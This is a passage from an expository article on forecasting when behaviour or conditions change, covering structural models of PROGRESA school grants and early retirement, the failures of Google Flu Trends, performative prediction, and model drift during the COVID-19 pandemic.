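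In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another baby and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. They consider how these choices will affect the rest of their lives. To predict the response to PROGRESA, Todd and Wolpin added the grants to family income and solved the model again.

| Children aged 12–15 | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
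| Attendance in treated villages, 1997 | 62.9% | 69.5% |
| Attendance in treated villages, 1998 | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| *Predicted attendance in treated villages, 1998* | *74.9%* | *77.1%* |
| Attendance in control villages, 1997 | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| Attendance in control villages, 1998 | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Measured effect of the grants (percentage points) | 7.9 to 11.5 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| *Predicted effect of the grants (percentage points)* | *6.4 to 10.1* | *7.7 to 10.8* |

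The measured effects are ranges because Todd and Wolpin measured them in three ways. They compared treated villages with control villages, treated villages before and after the grants, and the changes in the two groups. The predicted effects vary with the group and year to which they applied the grants.

The predicted attendance rates were within one percentage point of the actual ones, whereas the persistence baseline, which repeats the 1997 rates, was 11.5 points too low for girls and 6.8 for boys. The baseline did better than the model for children aged 6 to 11, 97.6% of whom already attended in 1997. Its errors for this group were about 1 point, compared with about 1.5 for the model.

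For boys, the model predicted the level much better than the change. It overstated the effect of the grants but missed a rise of 3.7 points in the control villages, where nobody received a grant, and the two errors largely cancelled. Control families may have kept their sons in school because they expected to join the programme later, which would be an example of the behaviour Lucas described. Todd and Wolpin found no strong evidence of this, and chance could also explain the result. With 262 boys in the treated group and 182 in the control group, the standard error of the difference in 1998 is roughly 4 points, so the experiment does not rule out an effect as large as predicted. In the full survey, which included landowning families, boys gained about as much as girls.

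Errors also cancelled across ages. At ages 12 and 13, predicted attendance was 1.2 percentage points too low for girls and 1.8 too low for boys. At 14 and 15 it was too high. The model predicted 57.3% for girls and 65.6% for boys, but actual attendance was 51.3% and 61.2%. (The working paper swaps the two figures for older girls, but only 51.3% is a possible share of the 78 girls in that group, and it also fits the total.) The model did worst for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, overstating attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. These are the children for whom work is a realistic alternative to school, and the evidence on their wages was thin. Todd and Wolpin's comparison of actual and predicted wages covers only 114 boys and 49 girls, and the predictions were on average 10% too high for boys and 28% too high for girls.

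### An early-retirement offer

Researchers used PROGRESA to test a single structural model. *Three Models of Retirement* (Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise, 1992) compared structural models with simpler ones, using records from a large American firm. In 1982 the firm unexpectedly offered a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary to office workers who retired that year. The offer was open to those aged 55 to 65 with pension rights and to everyone over 65. Lumsdaine and colleagues fitted their models to data on which of 993 men aged 50 or over left in 1980, then predicted departures among the 800 who were still there in 1982. They counted everyone who left as retired, though some probably took other jobs.

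The simpler models were probits, which turn a weighted sum of variables such as age or pension wealth into a probability of leaving. The structural models compare a man's prospects at different retirement dates. Leaving out random terms and the chance of dying, the value in year t of retiring in year r is

V_t(r) = Σ_(s=t to r−1) β^(s−t) × Y_s^γ + Σ_(s=r to S) β^(s−t) × (k × B_s(r))^γ,

where Y_s is his salary in year s, B_s(r) is the pension he would receive that year, and S is the last year of his life. Three numbers describe his preferences: β is the weight he gives to next year relative to this one, γ determines how satisfaction rises with income, and k is how much more a dollar is worth without work. In the "option value" model, he stays as long as some later date has a higher expected value than leaving now. The estimates were 0.895 for β, 0.61 for γ and 1.48 for k. The bonus makes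 leaving in 1982 more valuable but does not change these numbers.

The dynamic programming model also accounts for a man's ability to postpone his decision until he knows more. Suppose leaving next year is worth 100, and leaving the year after is equally likely to be worth 80 or 120, depending on news due next year. In the option value model, waiting is worth 100, the expected value of either date. It is worth 110 under dynamic programming, because he can choose after hearing the news.

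The table shows a chi-square statistic for the gap between predicted and actual retirements by age. Lower values mean more accurate predictions, but values are comparable only within a column.

| Model | 1980, used for fitting | 1982, with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, extreme value errors | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal errors | 40.7 | 25.0 |
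| Probit: gain from waiting, with assumed preferences | 59.1 | 180.3 |
| Probit: the same gain, plus age | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Probit: salary, pension and Social Security variables | 28.2 | 67.5 |

The probit with salary and pension variables fitted 1980 better than any structural model in the table but predicted 1982 worse than all of them. It greatly overstated the response to the bonus. Its pension variables do change with the bonus, but they cover only one year ahead, so they leave out most of what a man gives up by leaving. The probit with age predicted almost no response. Age is a good guide to departures under existing pension rules, but it does not change when a bonus is offered.

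Even the structural forecasts were far from exact. The next table compares the option value model with actual departures at selected ages.

| Age | Left in 1981 | Left in 1982 | Predicted for 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1% | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| 57 | 6.6% | 10.5% | 23.2% |
| 60 | 11.3% | 42.5% | 42.4% |
| 62 | 28.1% | 56.6% | 49.8% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 71.4% | 44.5% |
| 65 | 60.0% | 89.5% | 45.4% |

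At age 60 the forecast was almost perfect, but repeating the 1981 rate would have been more accurate at 55, 57 and 65. Some of these errors predated the offer. In 1980, 85% of the 65-year-olds had left, compared with 35% in the fitted model. Lumsdaine and colleagues attributed the gap to an effect of turning 65 that was unrelated to pay or benefits.

They concluded that dynamic programming was no better than the simpler option value model, although the dynamic programming model's chi-square statistics for 1982 are somewhat lower. They had suggested that a more complex model might be less realistic, because it can require calculations most people could not do. In a follow-up, *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement* (1992), they again found that both models predicted the response to a special retirement offer "rather well".

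### Are preferences fixed, and how large is the problem?

A model can predict behaviour well even if it measures people's preferences incorrectly. The two dynamic programming models differed mainly in the assumed distribution of random influences, yet the estimate of β, the value today of a dollar next year, was 0.62 in one and 0.92 in the other. At least one estimate must be wrong, because both describe the same men, but both models predicted the response to the bonus fairly well.

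The two models agreed less about a policy that nobody had tried. When Lumsdaine and colleagues simulated an end to early Social Security benefits at 62, the predicted share of 62-year-olds who retired fell by 9 percentage points in the first model and 4 in the second. Re-estimating the second model without the firm's own pension increased the predicted fall to 21 points. A structural model that omits an important constraint can therefore predict badly, and a model's accuracy on one policy is limited evidence that it will be accurate on another.

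Preferences may also change. A school grant could persuade parents that education matters more than they had thought, and the habit of retiring at 65 may have grown out of old pension rules. If so, the habit could fade some years after the rules change, too late for a one-year test to detect. Wages and prices can change too. Todd and Wolpin calculated that if child wages rose by 25% because fewer children were working, the gain in years of schooling would be 15% smaller for girls and 31% smaller for boys.

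In another reply to Lucas, Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that his critique also applies to his own strategy for evaluating policy, according to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. Lucas compared rules that people know and expect to last. But if governments change their rules, people who forecast sensibly will expect further changes, and a model that leaves this out misdescribes their expectations. Lucas saw little hope of accurate forecasts for one-off policies, because nobody can tell what rule people think such a policy follows.

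Lucas argued that fitted relations can change, but his critique does not establish how often they change enough to matter. He expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. Keynesian economists doubted that his argument explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, and generally looked for other causes. The grants and the retirement offer do not show how often such changes matter either, because both were new to the people who received them. They test whether a model can predict responses to new incentives more than whether expectations about policy had distorted the old data. A firm that made retirement offers every few years would provide a better test, since workers might delay retirement until the next one.

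Structural models do not always predict better than non-structural ones. Todd and Wolpin cite an earlier study of young men's careers by Keane and Wolpin, in which a structural model forecast white-collar employment better than a non-structural one but blue-collar employment worse. Neither the Mexican test nor the retirement test included machine learning. A flexible model trained only on families without grants has no examples of a grant to learn from, but theory can sometimes identify families without grants who face the same choice as families with them. For example, a family might have an income of 12,000 pesos, a child who could earn 6,000 and the offer of a 2,000-peso grant for sending the child to school. It would have 14,000 pesos if the child went to school and 18,000 if the child worked. A family without a grant faces the same choice if its income is 14,000 and its child could earn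 4,000. A flexible model could therefore predict the first family's decision from the decisions of families like the second.

Forecasting a grant's effect from child wages works only if parents treat the grant like any other money. Economists who later included the treated families' responses in their estimates found that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in child wages would have. If so, forecasts based on wages should have underestimated the grant's effect. Todd and Wolpin's generally did not, so either other errors offset this one or the finding depends on the model's other assumptions about families.

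## Google Flu Trends: a forecast built on search habits that changed

From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States, and later in other countries, from what people typed into Google's search engine. It contained no theory of how people make decisions, and its estimates could be right only if people kept searching about flu as they had before. The estimates were far too low in the spring of 2009 and far too high in the winter of 2012–13.

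### Turning searches into an estimate

Google Flu Trends predicted an official US statistic, the share of visits to healthcare providers made by patients with a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. As Kandula and Shaman (2019) explain in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, nearly 3,000 providers report these cases each week. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes the share on the Friday after the week ends and revises it as late reports arrive. Google's estimate was ready about a day after the week ended. Forecasters call such an estimate a nowcast, because it predicts a present value that nobody has measured yet.

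To choose the searches for Flu Trends, Google's engineers compared weekly counts for each of the 50 million most common searches from 2003 to 2007 with the CDC's figures. An automated procedure kept the 45 searches that matched best (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

Let Q be the share of all searches that are on this list, and P the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. The model was a straight line in log-odds, according to Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, whose authors worked at Google and the CDC:

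ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(Q/(1 − Q))

Google estimated a and b from past seasons. If both shares are small and b is close to 1, doubling the searches roughly doubles the estimate, whatever people's reasons for searching. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures on data from 2007–08, which Google had not used to fit the model.

Many of the chosen searches were not about flu itself. Cook and colleagues report that searches for complications such as pneumonia, often misspelt "pnumonia", made up 42% of the model's search volume. Only 14% of the searches on the list contained the word "flu".

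### The missed wave of 2009

In the spring of 2009, a new strain of flu, H1N1 (swine flu), spread from Mexico to the United States. At the peak of this first wave, the CDC's figure was 2.7% and Google's estimate was 1.5%. Olson and colleagues also added up the wave's flu-like illness above the normal level for the time of year, and the model's estimates accounted for only 3% of this excess.

People had changed what they searched for. Cook and colleagues found that searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's figures during the pandemic, but searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below the level expected from their earlier relationship with those figures. This was a concept shift, because the same volume of searches now went with more visits to the doctor. The season may have contributed, since people who fall ill in summer may use different words. There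 is also some evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic.

Correlation could hide the failure because it measures only whether two series rise and fall together. An estimate that was always half the true figure would have a perfect correlation of 1. From March to December 2009, the original model's correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.91, the same as before the pandemic, although it was only 0.29 during the first wave. Its root mean square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.8 percentage points over those ten months, up from 0.6 before the pandemic.

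Google launched a revised model in September 2009 that used about 160 searches. Searches for general and specific flu symptoms now made up 69% of the search volume, up from 8%, and 72% of the searches contained the word "flu". The revised model's correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but this was not a prediction, because Google had fitted the model to data that included that wave. In live use that autumn the model did fairly well, estimating a peak of 7.1% against the CDC's 7.7%.

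### The overestimates of 2011 to 2013

Google intended to update the model every year but did not revise it again until 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the model's estimates exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figure.

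According to Olson and colleagues, Google's estimate for 2012–13 peaked at 10.6%, compared with 6.1% for the CDC. Google's peak was only 1.7 times the CDC's, but it came three weeks later, when the CDC's figure had already fallen, so the ratio that week was higher. Both versions of the model fitted past data much better than they predicted new weeks. The original model explained 91% of the variation in the CDC's figures during the fitting period and 64% in later use, while the revised model explained 94% and then 73%.

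### Chance matches, news and a changing search engine

Lazer and colleagues argue that the selection method was bound to produce false matches, because Google searched 50 million candidates for those that fitted 1,152 data points. Castle's *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that a test which wrongly accepts one irrelevant variable in 10,000 will produce about one false match among 10,000 irrelevant candidates. The same test would produce about 5,000 false matches among 50 million candidates.

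But many of the false matches were probably not due to chance. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which tracked the flu because both peak in winter. A stricter test would not exclude such searches, since their correlation with flu is real and recurs every year. Testing the model on a season left out of the fitting would not reveal the problem either, because flu peaked in winter that season too. The first model failed its first real test, the summer wave of 2009, which is fairly strong evidence that it partly measured the time of year. This explains the later overestimates much less well, because irrelevant searches should produce errors in both directions, but Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks.

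Google attributed the errors of 2012–13 to heavy news coverage, which it said led healthy people to search for flu. News coverage could explain some of the sharp peak in early 2013. In the spring of 2009, searches for names of the disease rose from 3% to 11% of the volume in the revised model, and Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks from their analysis because of the intense media attention. But Lazer and colleagues point out that the estimates were too high for more than two years, and that earlier scares about bird flu and swine flu had not produced errors like these.

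Lazer and colleagues think changes to the search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google announced that it would suggest related searches. In February 2012 it announced that it would show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone who looked up the flu might then click on a suggested search for flu treatments, which would raise the count even if no more people were ill. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors.

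The timing and direction of the errors fit this explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the full list of searches in the model, so outsiders could not calculate what the estimates would have been without the new features. Searches that track the errors could also do so by chance, just as searches that track the flu could.

### Last week's figure as a forecast

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a persistence baseline, called the recency heuristic, which uses the CDC's figure for the previous week as the forecast for each week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the average absolute error was 0.20 percentage points for the baseline and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. These errors were calculated with the CDC's final numbers, which were not available at the time. With the first published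 numbers, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. Google's revisions did not close the gap, as the system's average error from the 2009 update onward was still 0.38.

The observation has to be recent, since repeating the figure from a year earlier gave an error of 0.73, worse than Google's. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), the same researchers added all or part of the latest weekly change to the forecast, which reduced the average error only slightly.

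Castle explains why the latest value helps after a break. Suppose the weekly figure varies around an average μ, with independent random noise of variance σ². A model that has learned μ has an expected squared error of σ². Last week's figure contains noise of its own, so using it as the forecast doubles the expected squared error to 2σ². Now let the average jump by δ without warning. Both forecasts miss the first week after the jump. From the second week on, the expected squared errors are

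- σ² + δ² for the model that still uses the old average, and
- 2σ² for last week's figure, which already includes the jump.

Last week's figure is therefore the better forecast after the break if the jump is larger than the noise (δ² > σ²). For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the average jumps by 1 point. The expected squared error of forecasting the old average rises from 0.09 to 1.09, while that of using last week's figure is 0.18 both before and after the jump. A forecast that uses the latest value adjusts to a change even if nobody notices it or understands its cause.

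Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the rule's simplicity. It has no parameters to estimate, so it cannot fit noise in old data. Castle instead credits how fast the forecast adapts. A forecast that always repeats the long-run average is just as simple, but it would have done badly in 2009. A complex model can also adapt quickly if it uses recent errors.

Castle also warns that the recency heuristic fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every week, last week's figure is always half the current one. The heuristic can never detect the start of an outbreak, which is what health officials most wanted from a nowcast. It does well on average partly because flu changes little in most weeks of the year.

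### Adding recent data to the searches

A forecaster can use the searches and the CDC's figures together, although the comparison above treats them as alternatives. Kandula and Shaman trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the CDC's final figure. Its inputs were the CDC's figures for the previous three weeks and Google's estimates for those weeks and the current one. The table compares the model's errors with those of Google's original estimates and of a standard time-series forecast that used only the CDC's figures. The errors cover the country and its ten health regions and are mean squared errors, which give large misses extra weight.

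| Season | Google's estimate | CDC figures only | Google's estimate corrected with CDC figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 2011–12 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 2012–13 | 5.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 2013–14 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 2014–15 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

In four of the five seasons, the combination beat both of the other forecasts, so the searches contained information that the CDC's past figures lacked. Kandula and Shaman conclude that critics judged the system too harshly, since Google had meant it to supplement official data, not replace them. They also show that the correction would have prevented the extreme failure of 2012–13 by removing 89% of the error. The searches improved forecasts while their relationship with the flu was fairly steady, but in 2012–13, when it changed most, a forecast that ignored them would still have been more accurate than one that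 corrected them.

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

The Lucas critique concerns people who respond to a new policy, but people can also respond to a forecast. A warning of a bad flu season may persuade them to stay at home, and the season is then milder than forecast. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict.

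Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, set out the standard definition. Let θ be the model's parameters, Z an observation and ℓ(Z, θ) the loss. D(θ) is the distribution of observations that results when people live with model θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z, θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model that was accurate on old data can have a high performative risk, because those data were collected before the model could affect people's behaviour. Developers can retrain the model on new data after each release, but each new version changes people's behaviour again.

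Suppose a health agency publishes a forecast that θ% of next month's doctor visits will be for flu. People take more precautions when the forecast is higher, so the actual share is (6 − 0.5θ)% on average. Before the agency published anything, the share was 6%, so its first forecast is 6%. The actual share is then 3%. The agency retrains and forecasts 3%, and people relax, so the share is 4.5%. The next forecasts are 4.5%, 3.75% and 4.125%, approaching 4%. A forecast of 4% produces a share of 4%, so retraining no longer changes the forecast. Lee and Zrnic call such a point performatively stable.

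Each retraining halves the forecast's distance from the stable point because people offset half of any change in the forecast. If they reacted three times as strongly, so that the share was 6 − 1.5θ, the stable forecast would be 2.4%, and each retraining would make the distance 1.5 times as large. A forecast that started at 3% would move to 1.5%, then 3.75%, then 0.375%.

If higher forecasts also made people's reactions more erratic, the agency could reduce its average squared error by forecasting slightly below the stable forecast, even though its forecasts would then be a little too low on average.

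In practice, the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic therefore describe the data in round t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) × D(θ) + α_t × P_t

P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect, and α_t is its share of the data. Under certain conditions on the loss and on how smoothly people respond, each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − α_t) × εβ/μ. ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how much a change in the data shifts the slope of the loss, and μ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In Castle's example, μ was an average. For the agency, with squared error, εβ/μ is 0.5.

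Suppose now that half of the agency's data comes from patients who never see the forecast, so α is 0.5. At first, 4% of these patients' visits are for flu, and the agency correctly forecasts 4%. Then a new virus doubles that share to 8%. The overall share is now 7 − 0.25θ, and the stable forecast is 5.6%. The agency forecasts 4%, but the actual share is 6%. It then forecasts 6% and the share is 5.5%, and when it forecasts 5.5% the share is 5.625%. Each error is a quarter of the previous one. The errors shrink faster than before because fewer people react to the forecast. But if the virus changed every month, the agency would always be adjusting to conditions that had already passed.

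Lee and Zrnic prove a general version of this trade-off. Outside influences make retraining settle faster if they are steady, but the total loss can grow with the distance the stable point moves. They illustrate this with credit records of 30,000 people and simulated applicants who changed some of their details to get a better score. Increasing the outside part's share of the data made retraining more successful when that part was fixed, but less successful when it changed at random in every round.

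### How much of the flu system's failure was performative

Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 wave when a new virus arrived in spring and people searched for different things. Neither change depended on Google's estimates, so the miss does not fit the definition of performative prediction. In Lee and Zrnic's terms, it was a change in P_t. The model also included irrelevant searches that tracked the winter. Choosing them was a mistake in building the model and required no change in behaviour, so it does not fit the definition either.

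Google's changes to its search engine are a less obvious case, because the company that ran the flu model also altered the behaviour the model measured. Lazer and colleagues stress that search habits are partly a product of the search engine. But Google presumably introduced suggested searches to improve its main service, and would have done so without the flu model. The change therefore came from outside the model, even though the same company made it, and it also belongs in P_t.

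Google Flu Trends could have influenced its own estimates through news coverage, a performative effect. If journalists reported a high estimate and their readers then searched for flu, the next estimate would be higher. News about the flu season itself would also have increased searches, without involving the model. None of the studies of Google Flu Trends described here separated these two effects. Lazer and colleagues also warn that people may manipulate online data once they know it is being monitored, as political campaigns have done on Twitter, but they saw no sign of this in the flu estimates.

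Google could have measured a feedback loop only by varying the estimates that people saw. Lee and Zrnic analyse one such method, which releases two slightly different models at once, each to half of the population. If Google had published its flu estimates in some cities and withheld them in similar ones, a difference in searches between the two groups would have shown how much the published estimates affected the searches used to produce them.

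## The first pandemic year: forecasts made across an abrupt break

Within weeks in early 2020, the coronavirus changed how people worked, shopped, travelled and used hospitals. Anyone with a model fitted to earlier data could test how accurately it predicted behaviour after an abrupt break. They could test it again after governments lifted most restrictions. The model would become accurate again if people had only been responding to the emergency and went back to their old habits, but it would stay wrong if they had formed new ones.

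### Social scientists against simple forecasts

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of social, behavioural and data scientists forecast 12 monthly measures for the United States. Life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion were estimated from the wording of Twitter posts. Polls measured political polarisation and support for each main party. The other six measures were explicit and implicit bias about Asian Americans, African Americans and women's careers, measured among volunteers on a website. Every team received the same past data and could use any method.

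| | May 2020 tournament | November 2020 tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Past data supplied | January 2017 to March 2020 | January 2017 to September 2020 |
| Months to forecast | 12 | 6 |
| Measures on which the teams beat each of three simple forecasts | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Measures on which they beat the average of the three | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The organisers scored forecasts by mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

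MASE = (average size of the forecast errors) / (average month-to-month change in the past data)

The denominator is the error the persistence baseline would have made when forecasting one month ahead in the years before the tournament. If support for a party had typically moved by 0.5 percentage points a month, forecasts that missed by 1.5 points on average would have a MASE of 3. In May, the average MASE ranged from 1.04 for explicit gender–career bias, the easiest measure to forecast, to 5.92 for the hardest. The median MASE in an earlier large forecasting competition was 1.76.

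The numerator of MASE covers up to a year of the pandemic and the denominator covers single months from a calmer time, so a value above 1 does not mean that persistence would have done better. Comparisons over the same months are more informative. For these, the Collaborative used three simple forecasts: the historical average, a random walk built from past monthly changes, and a straight line fitted to part of the past data. The scientists did poorly against these in May and had mixed results in November, when their errors on polarisation were about twice those of the straight line. But beating all three is a strict requirement, because nobody knows beforehand which will do best.

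In May the organisers also gave the past data to 802 members of the public and asked for their forecasts. Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public. They did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two gender–career measures, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction.

The May forecasts were more accurate for the last six months (average MASE 2.59) than for the first six (3.16), although forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. Many teams had predicted little change from the values of early 2020. Several measures moved sharply and then began to return to their earlier levels, so the unrevised forecasts became more accurate. New data also helped. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the MASE for November to April was 2.54 for forecasts made in May and 1.99 for those made in the autumn. Newly recruited teams did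 as well as those revising earlier forecasts, which suggests that the extra six months of data mattered more than seeing one's own mistakes.

Forecasts based on past data were more accurate than those based on theory or intuition alone, which made up 42% of the May forecasts. Simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. Teams were also more accurate if they had members from several disciplines, a member who had published on the topic, or experience of earlier forecasting tournaments. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and teams that considered the likely course of the pandemic did not do significantly better. All these differences were small. After accounting for some measures being harder to predict than others, the recorded features of teams and methods explained only about 4% of the variation in error. Teams also chose their own methods and measures, so the comparison does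 not show that a given team would have improved by switching to a simpler model.

### Models trained before March 2020

The scientists knew that a pandemic had begun, but companies and hospitals were using models whose training data contained nothing like it. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that an international airline used to predict whether a customer would buy extras with a ticket. The model was trained on data from March to December 2019, and the researchers tracked its performance from January 2020 to April 2021. Its AUROC fell from 75% in training to 50%, which is no better than chance. Some of the drop could be due to overfitting, although the developers had cross-validated the model before using it.

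The mix of customers had changed. They booked closer to departure, travelled alone more often and bought more one-way tickets, and the airline moved to shorter routes. Garg and colleagues also found concept shift, meaning that customers with the same recorded features had become more or less likely to buy. But the five features they analysed do not include the price of the extra, so price changes could explain this shift.

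How much accuracy a model loses when conditions change can depend on whose past behaviour it uses. *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility* (2024) compared three ways to predict the next place a person would visit. The models were trained on data up to 11 March 2020 and tested on the following five months. By the last month, a model based on each person's own past movements had lost 44% of its predictive power. A model based on how people in general move between places lost 4.5% between the first and last months, and a mixture of the two lost 5.3%. Someone who stops going to the office breaks a personal routine but may still move around the neighbourhood much as other people do. These percentages compare each model with its own earlier accuracy, so they don't show which model was most accurate. The test ended in August 2020, too soon to show whether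 the old routines returned.

Hospital data cover a longer period. US emergency visits fell by 42% early in the pandemic, according to research cited in *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability*. *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* (Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of monthly visits with actual visits at four American emergency departments. The average error was 3.9% from March 2018 to January 2020, 15.2% from February 2020 to February 2022, and 6.4% from March 2022 to April 2023. Forecasts for the children's department were the least accurate in all three periods, with errors of 6.4%, 25.2% and 12.3%. The next table gives the errors for the three adult departments.

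| Forecasting method | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing, no seasons | 5.0% | 13.0% | 5.6% |
| Excel's seasonal smoothing | 2.2% | 16.7% | 4.3% |
| Holt-Winters, 12 months of data | 2.4% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| Holt-Winters, 24 months of data | 2.6% | 8.9% | 4.0% |

The method with the lowest error before the pandemic had the highest error during it, so choosing a method by its accuracy in the stable period would have been a mistake.

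All four methods use exponential smoothing, which updates its estimates as new data arrive. In the simplest version, the new estimate is

w × latest value + (1 − w) × old estimate,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.3 and a hospital's monthly visits drop from 10,000 to 6,000. The first forecast is 4,000 too high, the next is 2,800 too high and the one after that is 1,960 too high. By the time the forecast has nearly caught up, visits may have risen again. Holt-Winters also updates a trend and a seasonal pattern, which brings another risk. After one empty April, it may treat April as a quiet month and forecast too few visits the following year.

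### What retraining achieved

Smoothing methods update continually, but most other models need someone to retrain them. The grocery delivery company Instacart had a model that predicted whether a shop would have a given product in stock. Fortune (2020) reports that, from mid-March, a measure of how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%, which prompted engineers to retrain the model. VentureBeat describes a drop of nearly 30% in the share of ordered items found, so the fall may partly measure empty shelves rather than wrong predictions. Instacart blamed disrupted supply chains and labour shortages as well as changes in customers' behaviour. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* reports that the company doubled how often it ran the model, but none of these accounts gives the model's accuracy after retraining.

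*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports how retraining during the pandemic affected models that predict entries in business records. These models return a set of possible answers, and their coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right one. Among the three tasks where the pandemic harmed performance most, retraining every quarter raised coverage by 18.9 percentage points for shipping conditions and 15.5 for payment terms. Coverage on the third task rose only from 0% to 2.2%. None of these gains is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Most of the improvement came in the last two months of the test period, presumably because enough new examples had to accumulate first. Standard tests for distribution shift were of little use in deciding which models to retrain, because they detected a shift in all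 eight tasks and the size of the shift was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage.

Another remedy is to record what has changed. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) added a small correction, based on data about people's movements, to day-ahead forecasts of hourly electricity demand. It estimated the correction from the forecast errors of the first days of lockdown. From then until the end of June 2020, the correction reduced the error by roughly 25–40%, or 2 to 4 percentage points. Movement was a proxy for causes the old models had left out, such as closed offices, and a simple correction needed far fewer new observations than a full model would.

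Retraining a model once may not keep it accurate. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) advises retailers to monitor their models in real time and retrain them whenever accuracy drops. Its example is supermarket customers who came less often than before the pandemic but bought more on each visit. A model trained on such data would become inaccurate again if customers returned to their old routine.

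### Did the old habits return?

Comparing a model trained before the pandemic with one trained during it can help separate a temporary response from a lasting change. Suppose a clinic had 100 visits a day before the pandemic and 60 under restrictions. The table shows how far each model's prediction would be from the actual number of visits.

| | Under restrictions: 60 visits | Afterwards, old habits return: 100 visits | Afterwards, some change lasts: 85 visits |
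|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, forecasts 100 | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| Model retrained under restrictions, forecasts 60 | 0 | 40 | 25 |

If the response was temporary, the old model recovers fully and the retrained one fails. If part of the change lasts, both need replacing.

Napoli and colleagues' study of emergency departments is not a clean version of this test, because its forecasts kept adapting. Errors fell most of the way back to their pre-pandemic level but remained about two-thirds above it. This could be because patients' habits had changed permanently, new waves of infection kept disrupting them, or the methods were still using data from the worst months.

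A study of a hospital in Mallorca comes closer to the test. In *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on emergency visits from December 2015 to February 2018. The model used the calendar, the weather, and the numbers of residents and tourists, but not recent patient numbers. From March 2019 to February 2020, its error was about 9% for morning shifts, 10% for afternoons and 12% for nights. The researchers then left out the pandemic months and applied the same model to 2022 without retraining. Errors were considerably higher for mornings and afternoons and in every age group, but not for nights.

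The old model's accuracy had not recovered, so something beyond the emergency itself had changed, though the pandemic may not have been the cause. The 2022 test came almost four years after the training data ended, compared with one year for the earlier test, and patient numbers had been growing steadily. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes in its training data, so its predictions cannot rise beyond the range of that data. Gradual change alone could therefore have caused some of the loss of accuracy. Crisafulli and colleagues recommend retraining but had too little post-pandemic data to try it.

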